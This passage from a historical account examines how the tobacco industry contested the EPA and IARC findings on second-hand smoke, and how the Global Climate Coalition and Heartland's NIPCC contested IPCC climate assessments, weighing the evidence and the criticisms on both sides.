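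The EPA replied in *Setting the Record Straight* (1994) that it had tested only for an increase in risk, since nobody expected tobacco smoke to prevent cancer. A one-sided test at the usual 5% level has the same lower limit as a 90% confidence interval. The agency said it had used one-sided tests in both drafts, and 90% intervals in its assessments of radon, dioxin and other pollutants.

The choice of interval mattered less than either side's arguments suggested. The published figures imply a 95% interval of roughly 1.01 to 1.38, which barely excludes 1. Critics had a stronger argument when they said that adding one more large study could eliminate so narrow a margin. They meant a study of Missouri women by Ross Brownson and colleagues, which found no overall increase in risk. Philip Morris (1994) asked in newspaper advertisements why the agency had left it out. EPA answered that the study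 had appeared after its cut-off date, that it did find a significant increase among the most exposed women, and that the Group A classification would stand without the pooled figure.

The advertisements concentrated on lung cancer, where the statistics were most open to attack. The agency had also estimated that second-hand smoke caused 150,000 to 300,000 cases of bronchitis, pneumonia and similar infections a year in babies and toddlers, and the companies did not dispute this in their campaign.

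Some of the criticism was fair, and some came from scientists with no industry ties. The agency should have fixed its statistical test in advance or explained the change. The figure of 3,000 deaths was more precise than the calculation could support, since more than two-thirds of the deaths were attributed to exposures that most of the studies had not measured directly. These are good reasons to doubt the estimate, but weaker reasons to doubt that second-hand smoke causes lung cancer. A larger US study by Fontham, Buffler and colleagues (1994) found a statistically significant increase of about 30% in lung cancer risk among women married to smokers.

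Landman and Glantz attribute a delay of two and a half years to Philip Morris. That is also the time between the first public draft, in June 1990, and the final report. Some of the delay was ordinary peer review, because during that time the agency's independent Science Advisory Board reviewed two drafts and the staff substantially rewrote the first. The board unanimously endorsed the final conclusions.

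### The ruling and the appeal

Philip Morris, R.J. Reynolds and several other tobacco businesses sued the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) in North Carolina in June 1993. Five years later a federal judge, William Osteen, ruled largely in their favour. He found that the EPA had excluded the industry, although the law governing the work required an advisory group with an industry representative. He also wrote that the agency had "publicly committed to a conclusion before research had begun" and had adjusted scientific norms to support it (quoted in the Los Angeles Times, *Judge Faults EPA Findings on Secondhand Smoke Impact*). He annulled the chapters on lung cancer and left those on children's illnesses in place.

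Osteen called the agency's reasoning circular because it had assumed that second-hand smoke was harmful in order to justify a test that made harm easier to find. The criticism has some merit, but the assumption came from decades of evidence on smokers, not from the 30 studies the agency was testing.

In *Flue-Cured Tobacco Cooperative Stabilization Corporation* (2002), a three-judge panel of the Fourth Circuit unanimously set the ruling aside. The judges reasoned that courts can review an agency's action only if it has legal consequences, and that Congress had expressly barred the agency from regulating under this law. They therefore treated the report as research, which the companies could not challenge in this way. They did not decide whether the agency had broken the rules on its advisory group or whether its statistics were sound. The judge who wrote the opinion was a lifelong smoker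 who grew tobacco on his farm.

The companies eventually lost the case, but for more than four years they could say that a federal judge had thrown out the government's findings. Matthew Myers of the National Center for Tobacco-Free Kids told the Los Angeles Times that the judge's ruling might temporarily set back smoking restrictions but would not stop them.

The industry used similar arguments against individual non-smokers who sued it. In *Challenging the epidemiologic evidence on passive smoking*, Francis, Shea and Samet compared the testimony of the industry's expert witnesses with criticisms of epidemiology in publications it had funded. But an Australian judge rejected the industry's defence of an advertisement that called the evidence inconclusive, and in 1997 the companies settled a class action by American flight attendants for $349 million.

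### IARC's European study

IARC coordinated a study of second-hand smoke at 12 centres in seven European countries. The researchers compared 650 lung cancer patients who had smoked no more than 400 cigarettes in their lives with 1,542 similar people without the disease. They reported odds ratios, which are close to relative risks when a disease is rare. The odds ratio was 1.16 for people who had lived with a smoking spouse and 1.17 for people exposed at work, and both 95% confidence intervals included 1.

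Philip Morris had been preparing for the result since 1993. Elisa Ong and Stanton Glantz of the University of California, San Francisco, reconstructed its plans from internal documents and interviews in a 2000 *Lancet* paper. The company feared that the study, and an IARC evaluation that might follow, would lead to new restrictions on smoking in Europe. According to a 1993 memo, which *The Independent* also reported, it aimed to delay the study, influence the wording of its conclusions and limit its effect on governments and public opinion. Consultants approached the investigators to learn about the results in advance. The company also planned its own research, a press campaign and lobbying. It budgeted $2 million for one year and up to $4 million for research, while the IARC study cost about $2 million over ten years.

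In March 1998, before the researchers had published their results, the *Sunday Telegraph* reported them under the headline "Passive smoking doesn't cause cancer – official" and accused the World Health Organization of withholding them. The organisation called the story false and misleading, but it spread. In Bangladesh, British American Tobacco sent the article to a newspaper that refused cigarette advertisements.

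The confidence interval for a smoking spouse ran from 0.93 to 1.44, so the data were compatible with a slight reduction in risk, no effect or an increase of up to 44%. The best estimate was a 16% increase, and a 20% increase fitted the data better than no increase. The study was also too small to settle the question. If the true increase was 19%, as the EPA had estimated, a study with this much uncertainty would reach statistical significance only about one time in three.

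| Study | Estimated relative risk from a spouse's smoke | Interval | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues, 1986 | 1.1 | 0.5–2.4 | No |
| EPA, 11 US studies pooled, 1992 | 1.19 | 1.04–1.35 (90%) | Yes |
| Fontham and colleagues, 1994 | 1.29 | 1.04–1.60 | Yes |
| Hackshaw and colleagues, 37 studies pooled, 1997 | 1.24 | 1.13–1.36 | Yes |
| IARC, 1998 | 1.16 | 0.93–1.44 | No |

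The estimates in the table differ little, and the IARC interval contains the other four, but someone who read only the last column would think there was a scientific controversy.

The study did contain some results that the industry could fairly cite. The researchers found no clear rise in risk with total exposure to a spouse's smoke. People exposed in childhood had a lower risk than others, a statistically significant difference (odds ratio 0.78). Few scientists believe that childhood exposure protects anyone, so this result probably shows how easily bias or chance can distort estimates of small risks. Calling the study inconclusive would have been reasonable. In 2002 an IARC working group considered all the evidence and classified second-hand smoke as a cause of cancer in humans.

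### Who wrote the reviews

Policymakers without time to read the studies might have turned to review articles, but these also disagreed. Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero examined why in a 1998 paper in the *Journal of the American Medical Association*. They collected 106 reviews of the health effects of second-hand smoke published between 1980 and 1995. Assessors scored the quality of each review without knowing who had written it. Barnes and Bero separately checked whether the authors had links to the tobacco industry, such as funding or repeated appearances at its symposia.

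Thirty-nine of the reviews, or 37%, concluded that second-hand smoke was not harmful. Authors with industry links had written 29 of these. They found no harm in 94% of their reviews, compared with 13% for other authors. After Barnes and Bero adjusted for each review's quality, topic, year and peer-review status, industry affiliation was the only factor associated with the conclusion, with an odds ratio of 88.

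Linked authors were about seven times as likely as other authors to find no harm (94% against 13%). The odds ratio of 88 is much higher because odds ratios become very large when one of the percentages is close to 100. It is also imprecise, with an interval from 16 to 477, because only two reviews by linked authors found any harm, but even the lower end is a very strong association.

The association does not show that money changed anyone's mind. Companies had good reason to hire scientists who already doubted the evidence, and such scientists had reason to accept. Ten reviews by authors with no known industry link also found no harm, so not all the doubt came from the industry. But the effect on someone trying to judge the state of the science was similar whether the industry had persuaded its authors or selected them. More than a third of all the reviews found no harm, compared with about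 one in eight of those by authors without known industry links. Quality scores would not have revealed the difference, and many of the reviews did not disclose who had paid for them.

### Smoke-free laws

The EPA's report had no legal force, but local and state governments used it almost immediately. *Health Effects of Passive Smoking*, by Americans for Nonsmokers' Rights, credits the report with setting off a wave of smoke-free laws. This may overstate the report's role, since the group campaigned for such laws and some places had passed them earlier. By Osteen's ruling in 1998, hundreds of states, cities and counties restricted indoor smoking, and California had banned it even in bars. These governments did not repeal their laws after the ruling, and more laws were passed while the appeal was pending.

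The industry did better at the national level. In 1994 the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration proposed a rule that would have restricted smoking in nearly every American workplace. The 16 Cities Study was meant to forestall this kind of regulation, and the agency withdrew the proposal in 2001. The study may have helped the companies, but they also lobbied heavily, and Republicans hostile to new workplace rules won control of Congress within months of the proposal. The agency pointed out that states, cities and employers had already acted to restrict smoking.

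Philip Morris had expected the European Commission to propose a binding restriction on workplace smoking in about 1995. The European Union never adopted one, but Ireland banned smoking in workplaces, including pubs, in 2004, and Italy, France and the United Kingdom soon passed broad restrictions. More than 70 countries now have comprehensive smoke-free laws. The United States has no such national law, although more than half of the states ban smoking in workplaces, restaurants and bars.

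## The Global Climate Coalition and the IPCC's second report

While tobacco companies were contesting the reviews of second-hand smoke, the producers and heavy users of fossil fuels faced a new official assessment. In 1988 the NASA scientist James Hansen warned the US Senate about global warming, and the United Nations founded the IPCC to assess climate change. Governments had agreed in 1987 to phase out the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, and companies that emitted greenhouse gases worried that they would be regulated next, according to The Intercept (2022). In June 1989 the National Association of Manufacturers, a US trade association, set up the Global Climate Coalition to represent them.

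### Members, money and arguments

In *Advocating inaction*, Brulle (2022) found from the coalition's tax filings, testimony to Congress and membership lists that it grew from 16 organisations to 79 in two years. Its founders included Shell, Texaco and the American Petroleum Institute, but oil and gas companies made up only about 15% of its members on average, while electric utilities and coal, steel and rail businesses made up about 45%. It separated from the manufacturers' association in late 1991 because only recognised non-profit organisations could take part in the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro.

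Members funded the coalition entirely through dues, which ranged from $2,500 to $10,000 per company in 1994. The coalition's income peaked at $1.7 million in 1997, and its recorded spending totaled $8.3 million. These sums are small for such large industries. By comparison, the tobacco companies' research council spent $18 million a year in the early 1990s.

By 1990 the coalition had settled on three arguments: the science was uncertain, cutting emissions would damage the economy, and any agreement must include developing countries. Only the first disputed the IPCC's account of the climate, so a legislator could accept all of the IPCC's science and still be persuaded by the other two.

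### The science committee

The coalition's Science and Technology Assessment Committee was responsible for the first argument. Lenny Bernstein, a scientist at Mobil, chaired it with Porter Womeldorff of the utility Illinois Power. The other members came from companies such as Exxon, Ford and General Motors, and from coal, oil and utility trade associations.

The coalition did much of its work inside the official process, attending IPCC meetings, commenting on drafts and summarising the findings for member companies. The Climate Investigations Center's *The Global Climate Coalition* (2019), a critical history drawn from the coalition's papers, reports that an "IPCC tracker" accounted for about 30% of the coalition's spending on committees in the mid-1990s, and more than $78,000 in 1996. The IPCC invites comments from industry, so none of this was improper in itself.

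The coalition was less open about who its people were. It registered 28 delegates at the UN climate negotiations in Geneva in July 1996, and another 17 people from its member companies attended under the names of eight other organisations. The three science committee members at the talks were among those who did not disclose the connection. Their agreement could look independent, as with Philip Morris's consultants in Europe.

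The committee also helped produce bulletins, short "backgrounders" and primers for legislators and journalists. At one meeting Womeldorff brought a list of topics on which the science was uncertain, including climate models, sea level and the sun's output, and the committee agreed to try to write something on each. An IPCC chapter also covers uncertainties, but its authors must weigh them against what scientists know.

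The coalition used outsiders for some subjects. In 1995 it sponsored a report from Accu-Weather, a commercial forecasting company, and released it just before governments met in Berlin to discuss limits on emissions. Accu-Weather concluded that severe weather had not increased and had no link to climate change. According to Brulle, climate scientists widely dismissed the report and cited contrary findings from the US National Climatic Data Center. The conclusion that severe weather had not increased was easier to defend than the conclusion that it had no link to climate change. The IPCC's second report found too little data to say whether weather extremes had changed worldwide, but a lack of data does not show that there is no link. In Berlin, governments agreed to negotiate numerical limits for developed countries.

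The committee also wanted a doctor who would question whether climate change threatened human health. It apparently failed to find one, and instead commissioned a paper from the American Council on Science and Health, a think tank that Mobil's foundation already supported. The coalition paid for the paper and obtained editorial discretion over the text. In 1997 the think tank published a report that called the health effects of climate change hypothetical and disclosed no industry funding. The report matches the description of the commissioned paper, but the Climate Investigations Center could not confirm that they were the same.

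### The draft primer of December 1995

In December 1995 Bernstein drafted a primer on climate science in response to the IPCC's second assessment. He wrote that the scientific basis for the greenhouse effect and for the potential impact of human emissions on the climate is "well established and cannot be denied", according to Climate Files' *1995 Global Climate Coalition Draft Climate Change Science Primer*. The draft also described the remaining uncertainties.

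Its last five pages examined "contrarian theories", which attributed warming to natural causes or disputed that it was happening. Bernstein thought they raised interesting questions but offered no convincing argument against the standard account. He was not persuaded by climatologist Patrick Michaels's doubts about the temperature record, and he called atmospheric physicist Richard Lindzen's evidence "still weak".

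The committee removed this section at a meeting in January 1996, according to minutes summarised by Climate Files. The Climate Investigations Center's *The Voice of Industry* quotes the version the committee approved, in which claims that humans had already had a significant impact on the climate "seem unsubstantiated".

The draft primer became public through a lawsuit. In *Industry Ignored Its Scientists on Climate*, a front-page New York Times story, Revkin (2009) contrasted it with a backgrounder in which the coalition had told legislators and journalists that the role of greenhouse gases was "not well understood". The Union of Concerned Scientists' *The climate deception dossiers* (2015) treats the primer as evidence that fossil fuel companies knowingly deceived the public.

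Christopher Monckton, a British critic of climate science, objected that Revkin had the order wrong. *Deliberate misrepresentation* (American Thinker, 2009) argues that the coalition made its public statement before its scientists gave their advice. Days later the newspaper published a correction for a different reason. According to SEJournal, Revkin had overlooked a later backgrounder that the coalition distributed in 1998 and that existed in some form as early as 1995. In it, the coalition accepted that greenhouse gases could contribute to warming and said that scientists disagreed about how much and how fast. Revkin called this oversight his worst misstep in 26 years as a journalist, but pointed out that the later backgrounder still left out the criticism of the contrarians.

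The innocent explanation has some merit. Committees routinely shorten drafts, and a primer can do without a chapter on theories its author considers wrong. The sentences that critics contrast also concern different questions. Someone could believe that greenhouse gases would eventually affect the climate and still doubt, in 1995, that anyone had detected the effect. Brulle writes that the memo showed that human-driven climate change was an established fact, but Bernstein's best-known sentence refers only to its potential.

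The innocent explanation is harder to reconcile with what the coalition published next. In its bulletin for December 1995, the month of Bernstein's draft, the coalition cited both Lindzen and Michaels and said that "no credible scientific evidence" showed that humans had caused the observed changes. Monckton's chronology also conflicts with the record. Climate Files' *1996 Global Climate Coalition Science and Technology April Minutes and Membership* describes a set of papers from four months after the draft, including a backgrounder that still called the role of greenhouse gases "not well understood" and still relied on Lindzen's and Michaels's work.

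Wanting a shorter primer would not explain why the committee went on promoting arguments that its own co-chairman had rejected. The coalition withheld an unfavourable judgement of its preferred experts from the people it was asking to trust them. It is harder to show that everyone involved disbelieved what they published. A manager from the Western Fuels Association, a coal group that ran its own campaign against what it saw as needless fear of climate change, joined the committee's leadership at about this time and may have thought that Bernstein was mistaken.

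### What changed in chapter 8

Chapter 8 of the IPCC's second report examined whether humans had already changed the climate. Scientists divide this question into detection, which is showing that a change is unusual compared with natural variation, and attribution, which is showing what caused it.

Edwards and Schneider (1997) explain in *The 1995 IPCC Report* that the evidence had recently improved. Michaels had correctly pointed out that models that included only carbon dioxide implied about 1°C of warming over the previous century, twice the observed amount. Researchers then added sulphate particles from burning coal and oil, which cool the air, mainly in the northern hemisphere. The models now produced a pattern of warming that resembled the observations more closely as the decades passed. The upper atmosphere was also cooling while the surface warmed, which greenhouse gases would cause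 but a brighter sun would not. Schneider put the chance of coincidence at roughly 10% based on the pattern alone, and thought the other evidence made it less likely.

The authors circulated a draft of chapter 8 on 9 October 1995. In late November delegates from 96 countries met in Madrid to approve the summary and accept the underlying chapters. Several oil-exporting and developing countries objected to chapter 8, and the Kenyan delegate proposed dropping it. The chairman sent the critics to work out new wording with the authors. The Kenyan delegate attended and changed his mind. Saudi Arabia had led the opposition but sent nobody. Schneider, who was there, recalled that the Saudi delegates often objected soon after receiving notes from the coalition's representative. His account is the most direct evidence that the coalition tried to influence the official text. The attempt failed, and the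 delegates approved a summary that found "a discernible human influence on global climate", in a paragraph made up mostly of caveats.

Ben Santer, a climate scientist at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, was the chapter's convening lead author. After Madrid he spent two days in a hotel room in England revising the chapter in response to comments. He delivered the new text before the full IPCC met in Rome in December and accepted the report. *Revisions to Chapter 8* (Santer 1996), an email to his fellow authors, contains the disputed passages and his explanation of the main changes.

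| Passage | Draft of 9 October 1995 | Published chapter |
|---|---|---|
| When will scientists be able to detect and attribute human influence? | "We do not know" | Any answer is subjective: some scientists say it is too early to tell, others that detection has already occurred, and few would claim unambiguous attribution |
| Studies so far | None has positively attributed the change to human causes | Sentence removed |
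| Concluding summary | Present, in addition to an executive summary | Removed, with about half the material moved to another section |
| Overall finding | The results "point towards a human influence on climate" | The evidence "now points towards a discernible human influence on global climate" |

### "Scientific cleansing"

In May 1996 the coalition sent reporters and legislators a nine-page analysis titled "The IPCC: Institutionalized 'Scientific Cleansing'". It alleged that after governments had accepted the chapter, someone had rewritten it without authority and removed statements of doubt for political reasons. The trade paper *Energy Daily* reported the charges on 22 May, and the *Washington Times* followed with an editorial two days later.

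The charges reached a much larger audience on 12 June, when the *Wall Street Journal* published "A Major Deception on Global Warming" by the physicist Frederick Seitz. Seitz was a former president of the National Academy of Sciences and had advised R.J. Reynolds on its medical research programme, but he was not a climate scientist. He wrote that he had never seen a more "disturbing corruption of the peer-review process" and held Santer responsible. He had not attended the meetings and did not contact Santer before publishing.

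Santer replied in a letter signed by about 40 other IPCC scientists and officials. They said he had made the changes to answer reviewers, as the rules required, and to bring the chapter into line with the others, none of which had two summaries. Santer had already pointed out in a reply to *Energy Daily* that more than four and a half pages of the published chapter dealt specifically with uncertainties. In his email to the other authors, he recalled fighting to include this material when many colleagues wanted to cut it because other chapters partly covered it.

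The *Energy Daily* article had quoted the new passage on detection only as far as the statement that any answer must be subjective. It left out the next sentences, according to which some scientists thought no answer was yet possible and few would claim unambiguous attribution. It also did not mention that the October draft already pointed towards a human influence. The World Energy Council, another body representing energy interests, judged that the IPCC report had "retained scientific integrity".

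The revisions did affect the tone. Someone who read "we do not know" in October and a description of differing opinions in June could reasonably have thought the authors had become more confident. An editorial in *Nature* called the coalition's analysis politically motivated and generally false, but suggested that the changes might have produced a "subtle shift" in favour of the report's broad conclusions.

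### Whether the rules allowed it

Paul Edwards, a historian of science, and Stephen Schneider, a climatologist, examined the procedure in detail. Schneider was not neutral, since he had helped draft the disputed text in Madrid and had signed Santer's letter, but he and Edwards did not simply endorse Santer's account.

Edwards and Schneider found good reasons for Santer to think he was acting properly. The rules required authors to respond to comments but set no deadline for doing so. When governments accepted a chapter, they were not agreeing to each word, as they were when they approved a summary. In its written review, the US government had called it "essential" that the authors modify the text after the discussion in Madrid, and John Houghton, who co-chaired the working group, had authorised the changes. No government supported the coalition's complaint. *Energy Daily* had reported that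 governments approved the old draft in Rome, but according to Edwards and Schneider, they accepted the revised one.

The IPCC's rules neither permitted nor prohibited changes to a chapter after its formal acceptance. Santer's claim that the rules required the revisions and the coalition's claim that he had broken them therefore both went somewhat too far. Edwards and Schneider thought the coalition's reading was mainly a distraction from the scientific findings, but conceded that it was "not completely implausible" on a legalistic view. They recommended that the IPCC write clearer rules.

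In 1999 the IPCC revised its procedures and introduced review editors, who check that authors have dealt properly with comments. Apart from minor corrections, authors may now change an accepted chapter only to make it consistent with the summary, and they must list those changes in writing. The IPCC had other reasons for reform, including the growing size of its reports, but these rules address the weakness that the coalition had exploited.

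The dispute also kept Santer from his research. He spent most of that summer answering the charges and gave dozens of interviews.

### Byrd-Hagel and the Kyoto Protocol

The science campaign peaked in the first half of 1996 but failed to persuade the negotiators. On 8 July, executives of 98 companies in the oil, steel, car, mining and utility industries urged President Clinton not to make any "premature agreements", according to the Global Policy Forum. On 17 July his representative in Geneva, Tim Wirth, announced that the United States would support binding targets, and quoted the IPCC report at length. An IPCC official later told Brulle that the attack was "totally ineffective".

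The coalition did much better in the Senate, where a treaty needs a two-thirds majority. It held weekly meetings with members of Congress and helped Senators Robert Byrd and Chuck Hagel gather support for a resolution. In July 1997 the Senate voted 95–0 that the United States should not sign a climate agreement that exempted developing countries from limits or would seriously harm the American economy. Neither condition depended on doubts about the science. Senators who wanted action on climate change, such as John Kerry, also voted for the resolution, which suggests that it would have passed easily without the coalition.

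That September the coalition and several trade associations launched a $13 million advertising campaign against the planned treaty. The campaign used the slogan "It's not global and it won't work" and warned of higher petrol prices. It cost more than the coalition spent on all its recorded activities between 1994 and 2001, and over 160 times as much as the IPCC tracker received in 1996. The comparison understates the scientific effort, because member companies paid the salaries of most of the committee's scientists. Even so, it suggests the companies thought attacking the treaty was more likely to succeed than disputing the science.

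The coalition also commissioned economic studies. One estimated in 1998 that the treaty would directly cost a family of four $2,700. An industry newsletter cited another that put the total cost as high as $120 billion, compared with White House estimates of $7 billion to $12 billion. Paul Bernstein, one of the economists who did this work, later said that they had deliberately not examined the full cost of failing to act. Such a study can calculate a policy's costs correctly and still mislead, because it omits most of the benefits.

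In December 1997, American negotiators nevertheless agreed to the Kyoto Protocol, which required developed countries to cut emissions to about 5% below 1990 levels. Clinton never submitted it to the Senate. The coalition tried to raise money for another campaign, but a former official told Brulle that "the appetite just wasn't there", since most members thought the Senate would block the treaty anyway.

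President George W. Bush abandoned the protocol in March 2001. In a letter to Hagel and three other senators, he objected that it exempted most of the world and would seriously harm the economy, the same two points as in the resolution. He also cited the "incomplete state of scientific knowledge", but as a reason for not regulating carbon dioxide from power plants.

The best-known evidence of the coalition's influence is a set of talking points for a State Department official's meeting with its members that June. She was to tell them that the president had rejected Kyoto "in part, based on input from you". Officials often flatter the groups they meet, and it is unclear from the note whether the input concerned science or cost. The coalition's public relations firm also claimed in promotional material that it had changed press coverage and helped persuade the Clinton administration to rely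 on voluntary measures in 1993.

Brulle told Grist that the coalition "achieved enormous success". In his history he notes that no government action succeeded in limiting US carbon emissions while the coalition existed, though he also lists other industry coalitions, large companies and conservative think tanks among the influences on policy. His account of the Kyoto dispute gives economic arguments the most weight. He calls the failure of the attack on the IPCC a major setback, after which the coalition could no longer plausibly say that the science was too uncertain.

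The science campaign probably mattered more before 1996. Until then the United States officially cited scientific uncertainty as its reason for opposing binding targets, and both the 1992 climate treaty and Clinton's 1993 plan left them out. Doubt also strengthens an argument about cost, because a politician who isn't sure that a danger is real will accept less expense to avoid it. But energy prices and the exemption for China and India gave the Senate enough reason to reject Kyoto. These concerns about cost and competitiveness can explain the American exit without the dispute over chapter 8, which could hardly have caused it alone.

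### Departures, closure and the lawsuits

The coalition's position on science eventually became a problem for its members. BP left in 1996, and eight more companies followed by 2000, including four other oil companies and two carmakers. A trade association of foreign carmakers that was considering whether to leave complained in an internal document that the coalition's message was that global warming had "no scientific basis". Ford left in 1999 and later wrote that it had questioned the science in the early 1990s before it "started listening". The coalition blamed Ford's departure on misinformation from "fringe environmental groups".

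Shareholders and campaigners had been pressing companies to leave, and companies had less reason to keep paying dues now that Kyoto appeared to have no chance in the Senate. In March 2000 the coalition reorganised to admit only trade associations, which let companies remain represented without being named as members. It announced its closure in January 2002. Fred Singer, a physicist who had spoken at its press conferences and raised objections from the floor in Madrid, later helped start the Heartland Institute's rival to the IPCC.

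Many of the science committee's papers survive because of lawsuits that the car industry supported. Dealers and manufacturers challenged Vermont's and California's limits on greenhouse gases from cars, and the carmakers' association had to hand over its files from the coalition. American cities and states have since used such documents to argue in lawsuits that oil companies misled the public about dangers the companies understood.

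Some of the papers are less useful for that purpose than others. In their case against BP and other companies, San Francisco and Oakland cited slides that a committee member had presented in 1996. Judge William Alsup observed at a 2018 hearing that the slides only summarised what the IPCC had reported. They showed that the companies knew of the findings, but not that they had any secret knowledge. Bernstein's draft is stronger evidence because it contains his own assessment of the contrarian theories, which the committee chose not to publish.

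## The Heartland Institute's Nongovernmental International Panel on Climate Change

The Global Climate Coalition attacked the IPCC's second report but never wrote a full assessment of its own. The physicist Fred Singer organised one. In 2003 he and a few other scientists met in Milan, during a UN climate conference, to plan what he called a "Team B", after a 1976 exercise in which outside analysts reassessed the CIA's estimates of Soviet military strength. The group became active in February 2007, when the IPCC published the first summary of its fourth assessment. That April it held a workshop in Vienna under a new name, the Nongovernmental International Panel on Climate Change (NIPCC).

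Singer's organisation, the Science and Environmental Policy Project, was one of the panel's three sponsors. The others were the Center for the Study of Carbon Dioxide and Global Change, which Craig Idso ran, and the Heartland Institute, a free-market think tank in Chicago. Heartland published the reports, and its staff edited them and organised their launch events.

### An imitation of the IPCC

The panel's initials add an N to the IPCC's. Like the IPCC's reports, its large volumes have lead authors, contributing authors, reviewers and a separate summary for policymakers, and their covers, contents pages and layout are similar. The NIPCC's *Physical Science* has nearly the same title as the IPCC's main 2013 volume, *The Physical Science Basis*.

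| Report | Date | Editor or lead authors | Nearest IPCC release |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Nature, Not Human Activity, Rules the Climate* | March 2008 | Singer | Fourth assessment, 2007 |
| *Climate Change Reconsidered* | June 2009 | Craig Idso, Singer | Between assessments |
| *Interim Report* | 2011 | Craig Idso, Robert Carter, Singer | Between assessments |
| *Climate Change Reconsidered II: Physical Science* | September 2013 | Craig Idso, Carter, Singer | Fifth assessment, first volume, the same week |
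| *Climate Change Reconsidered II: Biological Impacts* | 2014 | Craig Idso, Sherwood Idso, Carter, Singer | Fifth assessment, second volume, at about the same time |
| *Climate Change Reconsidered II: Fossil Fuels* | Summary October 2018, full volume March 2019 | Roger Bezdek, Craig Idso, David Legates, Singer | Report on 1.5°C of warming, three days after the summary |

The 2008 report was 48 pages long. Singer presented it as the summary for policymakers of a larger report, which did not appear until the following year. The IPCC also releases its summaries first, but in 2007 the full volume followed about three months later. *The Nongovernmental Report on Global Warming*, an article in The American Spectator by a member of Heartland's staff, puts the length of the NIPCC's 2009 report at 880 pages. The 2013 volume had about 1,200 pages and the 2014 volume more than 1,000.

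From 2013 the panel timed its reports to appear before the IPCC's. It released *Physical Science* a few days before the IPCC's volume, at a Washington event co-sponsored by the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. For *Biological Impacts*, the panel took eight "key risks" from a draft of the IPCC's next summary and announced that its findings refuted five of them. Releasing a report early gave journalists a contrary document to quote on the day the IPCC reported, but it also meant that the panel was responding to an unfinished text.

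### How the two panels work

When the IPCC's bureau chooses among the nominees for a chapter, it must aim for a range of views and include at least one author from a developing country. The NIPCC's lead authors instead recruited their own colleagues. For the 2013 volume, they assembled nearly 50 contributors and reviewers from 15 countries, according to the publisher's description on AbeBooks. Some of the panel's contributors had long careers in relevant sciences, but others, such as Christopher Monckton, who contributed in 2008, did not.

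The two panels also selected literature differently. IPCC authors work mainly from peer-reviewed research but may use other material if they justify it and make copies available. In the foreword to Singer (2008), *Nature, Not Human Activity, Rules the Climate*, Frederick Seitz promised an examination of the published literature "without bias and selectivity" and repeated his 1996 accusations against the IPCC. By 2013 the panel was describing a different method, in which its authors paid special attention to studies that the IPCC had overlooked or that argued against dangerous warming, according to *Heartland Institute climate change panel reveals science the UN suppresses*, a sympathetic column in the Washington Examiner.

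That would be a reasonable way to list the IPCC's omissions, but it is a poor way to find out what the evidence shows as a whole, because NIPCC chose studies partly by their conclusions. A volume can cite thousands of genuine papers and still have this problem. Yet NIPCC's *Climate Change Reconsidered II* called the series the most comprehensive and authoritative independent review of climate science from any source.

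The IPCC sends its drafts to outside experts and governments and later publishes their comments with the authors' replies. The publisher of the NIPCC's 2013 volume said the book had met the "common standards of peer-review". But the panel usually listed contributors and reviewers together, so readers could not tell who had checked whose work, and in 2014 several reviewers chose to remain anonymous. Journals use anonymous reviewers too, but an editor who did not write the paper normally selects them.

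Finally, the NIPCC did not need governments, or anyone else outside the panel, to agree to its summaries. In 2008 Singer thanked Heartland's president, Joseph Bast, and Diane Bast for turning his manuscript into a finished report, and both were among the editors of the Idso, Carter and Singer (2011) *Climate Change Reconsidered* interim report. Singer saw independence from governments as the panel's main advantage, and he was right that scientists do not normally ask diplomats to approve their sentences. But IPCC authors have to defend their wording against some diplomats who would like a weaker text, while Singer's authors did not have to persuade anyone who disagreed with them.

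### One claim in both reports

In 2007 the IPCC concluded that greenhouse gases from human activity had "very likely" caused most of the warming since the mid-20th century. In IPCC reports, "very likely" means a probability above 90%. Singer's panel used the same phrase to state the opposite conclusion, that natural causes were "very likely" to be dominant. It accepted that greenhouse gases could produce some warming but denied that they played a significant role.

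Both panels returned to the question in 2013. The IPCC now thought it "extremely likely", meaning a probability of at least 95%, that humans had caused more than half of the warming between 1951 and 2010. The NIPCC wrote that the speed and size of the warming between 1979 and 2000 were within the range of natural variability.

These statements cover different periods, so they conflict less than they appear to. The climate warms and cools naturally over years and decades, and a natural rise is usually followed by a fall. The longer a rise continues, the harder it is to attribute to natural variation. A climate scientist at San Jose State University, assessing the NIPCC's claim for Climate Feedback's *Report Heartland Institute sent to influence US teachers on climate change*, acknowledged that some models can produce as much warming as occurred between 1979 and 2000 without any outside cause.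 The claim may be true of those 22 years, but the IPCC was explaining 60 years of warming. Even for the shorter period, showing that natural variation could have caused the warming does not show that it did. The reviewer compared the argument to examining a baseball player's 100-home-run season one week at a time. No single week would look unusual, because a typical player sometimes hits three or four home runs in a week.

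The NIPCC also needed a natural cause for the warming, and it suggested that the sun mattered more than scientists recognised. The IPCC had estimated that, since 1750, carbon dioxide had changed the Earth's energy balance by 1.68 watts per square metre and the sun by 0.05. The sun could have had an equal effect only if the solar estimate was more than 30 times too small or some unknown process amplified the sun's influence. The cooling of the upper atmosphere was still evidence against a solar cause, as it had been in 1995.

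The panel's strongest point in 2013 was that surface temperatures had risen slowly since the late 1990s. The panel wrote that a phase of "temperature stasis or cooling" had begun. Many of the calculations behind this claim started in 1997 or 1998, when a strong El Niño made the world unusually warm. The oceans had also continued to gain heat. The years 2014, 2015 and 2016 then became the three warmest on record.

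### The case for a second opinion

Singer compared climate policy to major surgery, before which a sensible patient gets a second opinion. Václav Klaus, then president of the Czech Republic, had proposed in 2007 that the UN itself should organise a parallel panel and publish two competing reports. Singer distrusted the IPCC because its mandate referred to "human-induced climate change", which he thought committed it to finding a human cause. He also objected that governments paid most of the scientists and approved the summaries, that a small group wrote the conclusions politicians read, and that climate scientists with similar opinions reviewed one another's papers.

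The argument about the mandate has some basis in the IPCC's wording. But IPCC authors with a similar mandate had written the cautious October 1995 draft of chapter 8.

Some criticisms of the IPCC were correct. Its chairman, Rajendra Pachauri, had claimed that it relied entirely on peer-reviewed literature, and the EPA repeated this in a 2009 document, as Climate Audit's *EPA Response to Comments* (2010) pointed out. The IPCC's own rules allowed other sources. In January 2010 the IPCC admitted that its 2007 report was wrong to say that Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035, a claim from a source that was not peer-reviewed. The NIPCC's 2011 press release, reproduced in Curry's *NIPCC discussion thread* (2011), opened with the IPCC's use of secondary sources.

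The InterAcademy Council, which represents national science academies, reviewed the IPCC's procedures in 2010. It found the process successful overall but recommended clearer rules on unpublished sources, stronger review editors and a policy on conflicts of interest, which the IPCC adopted the next year. The glacier error had no bearing on whether humans were causing the warming.

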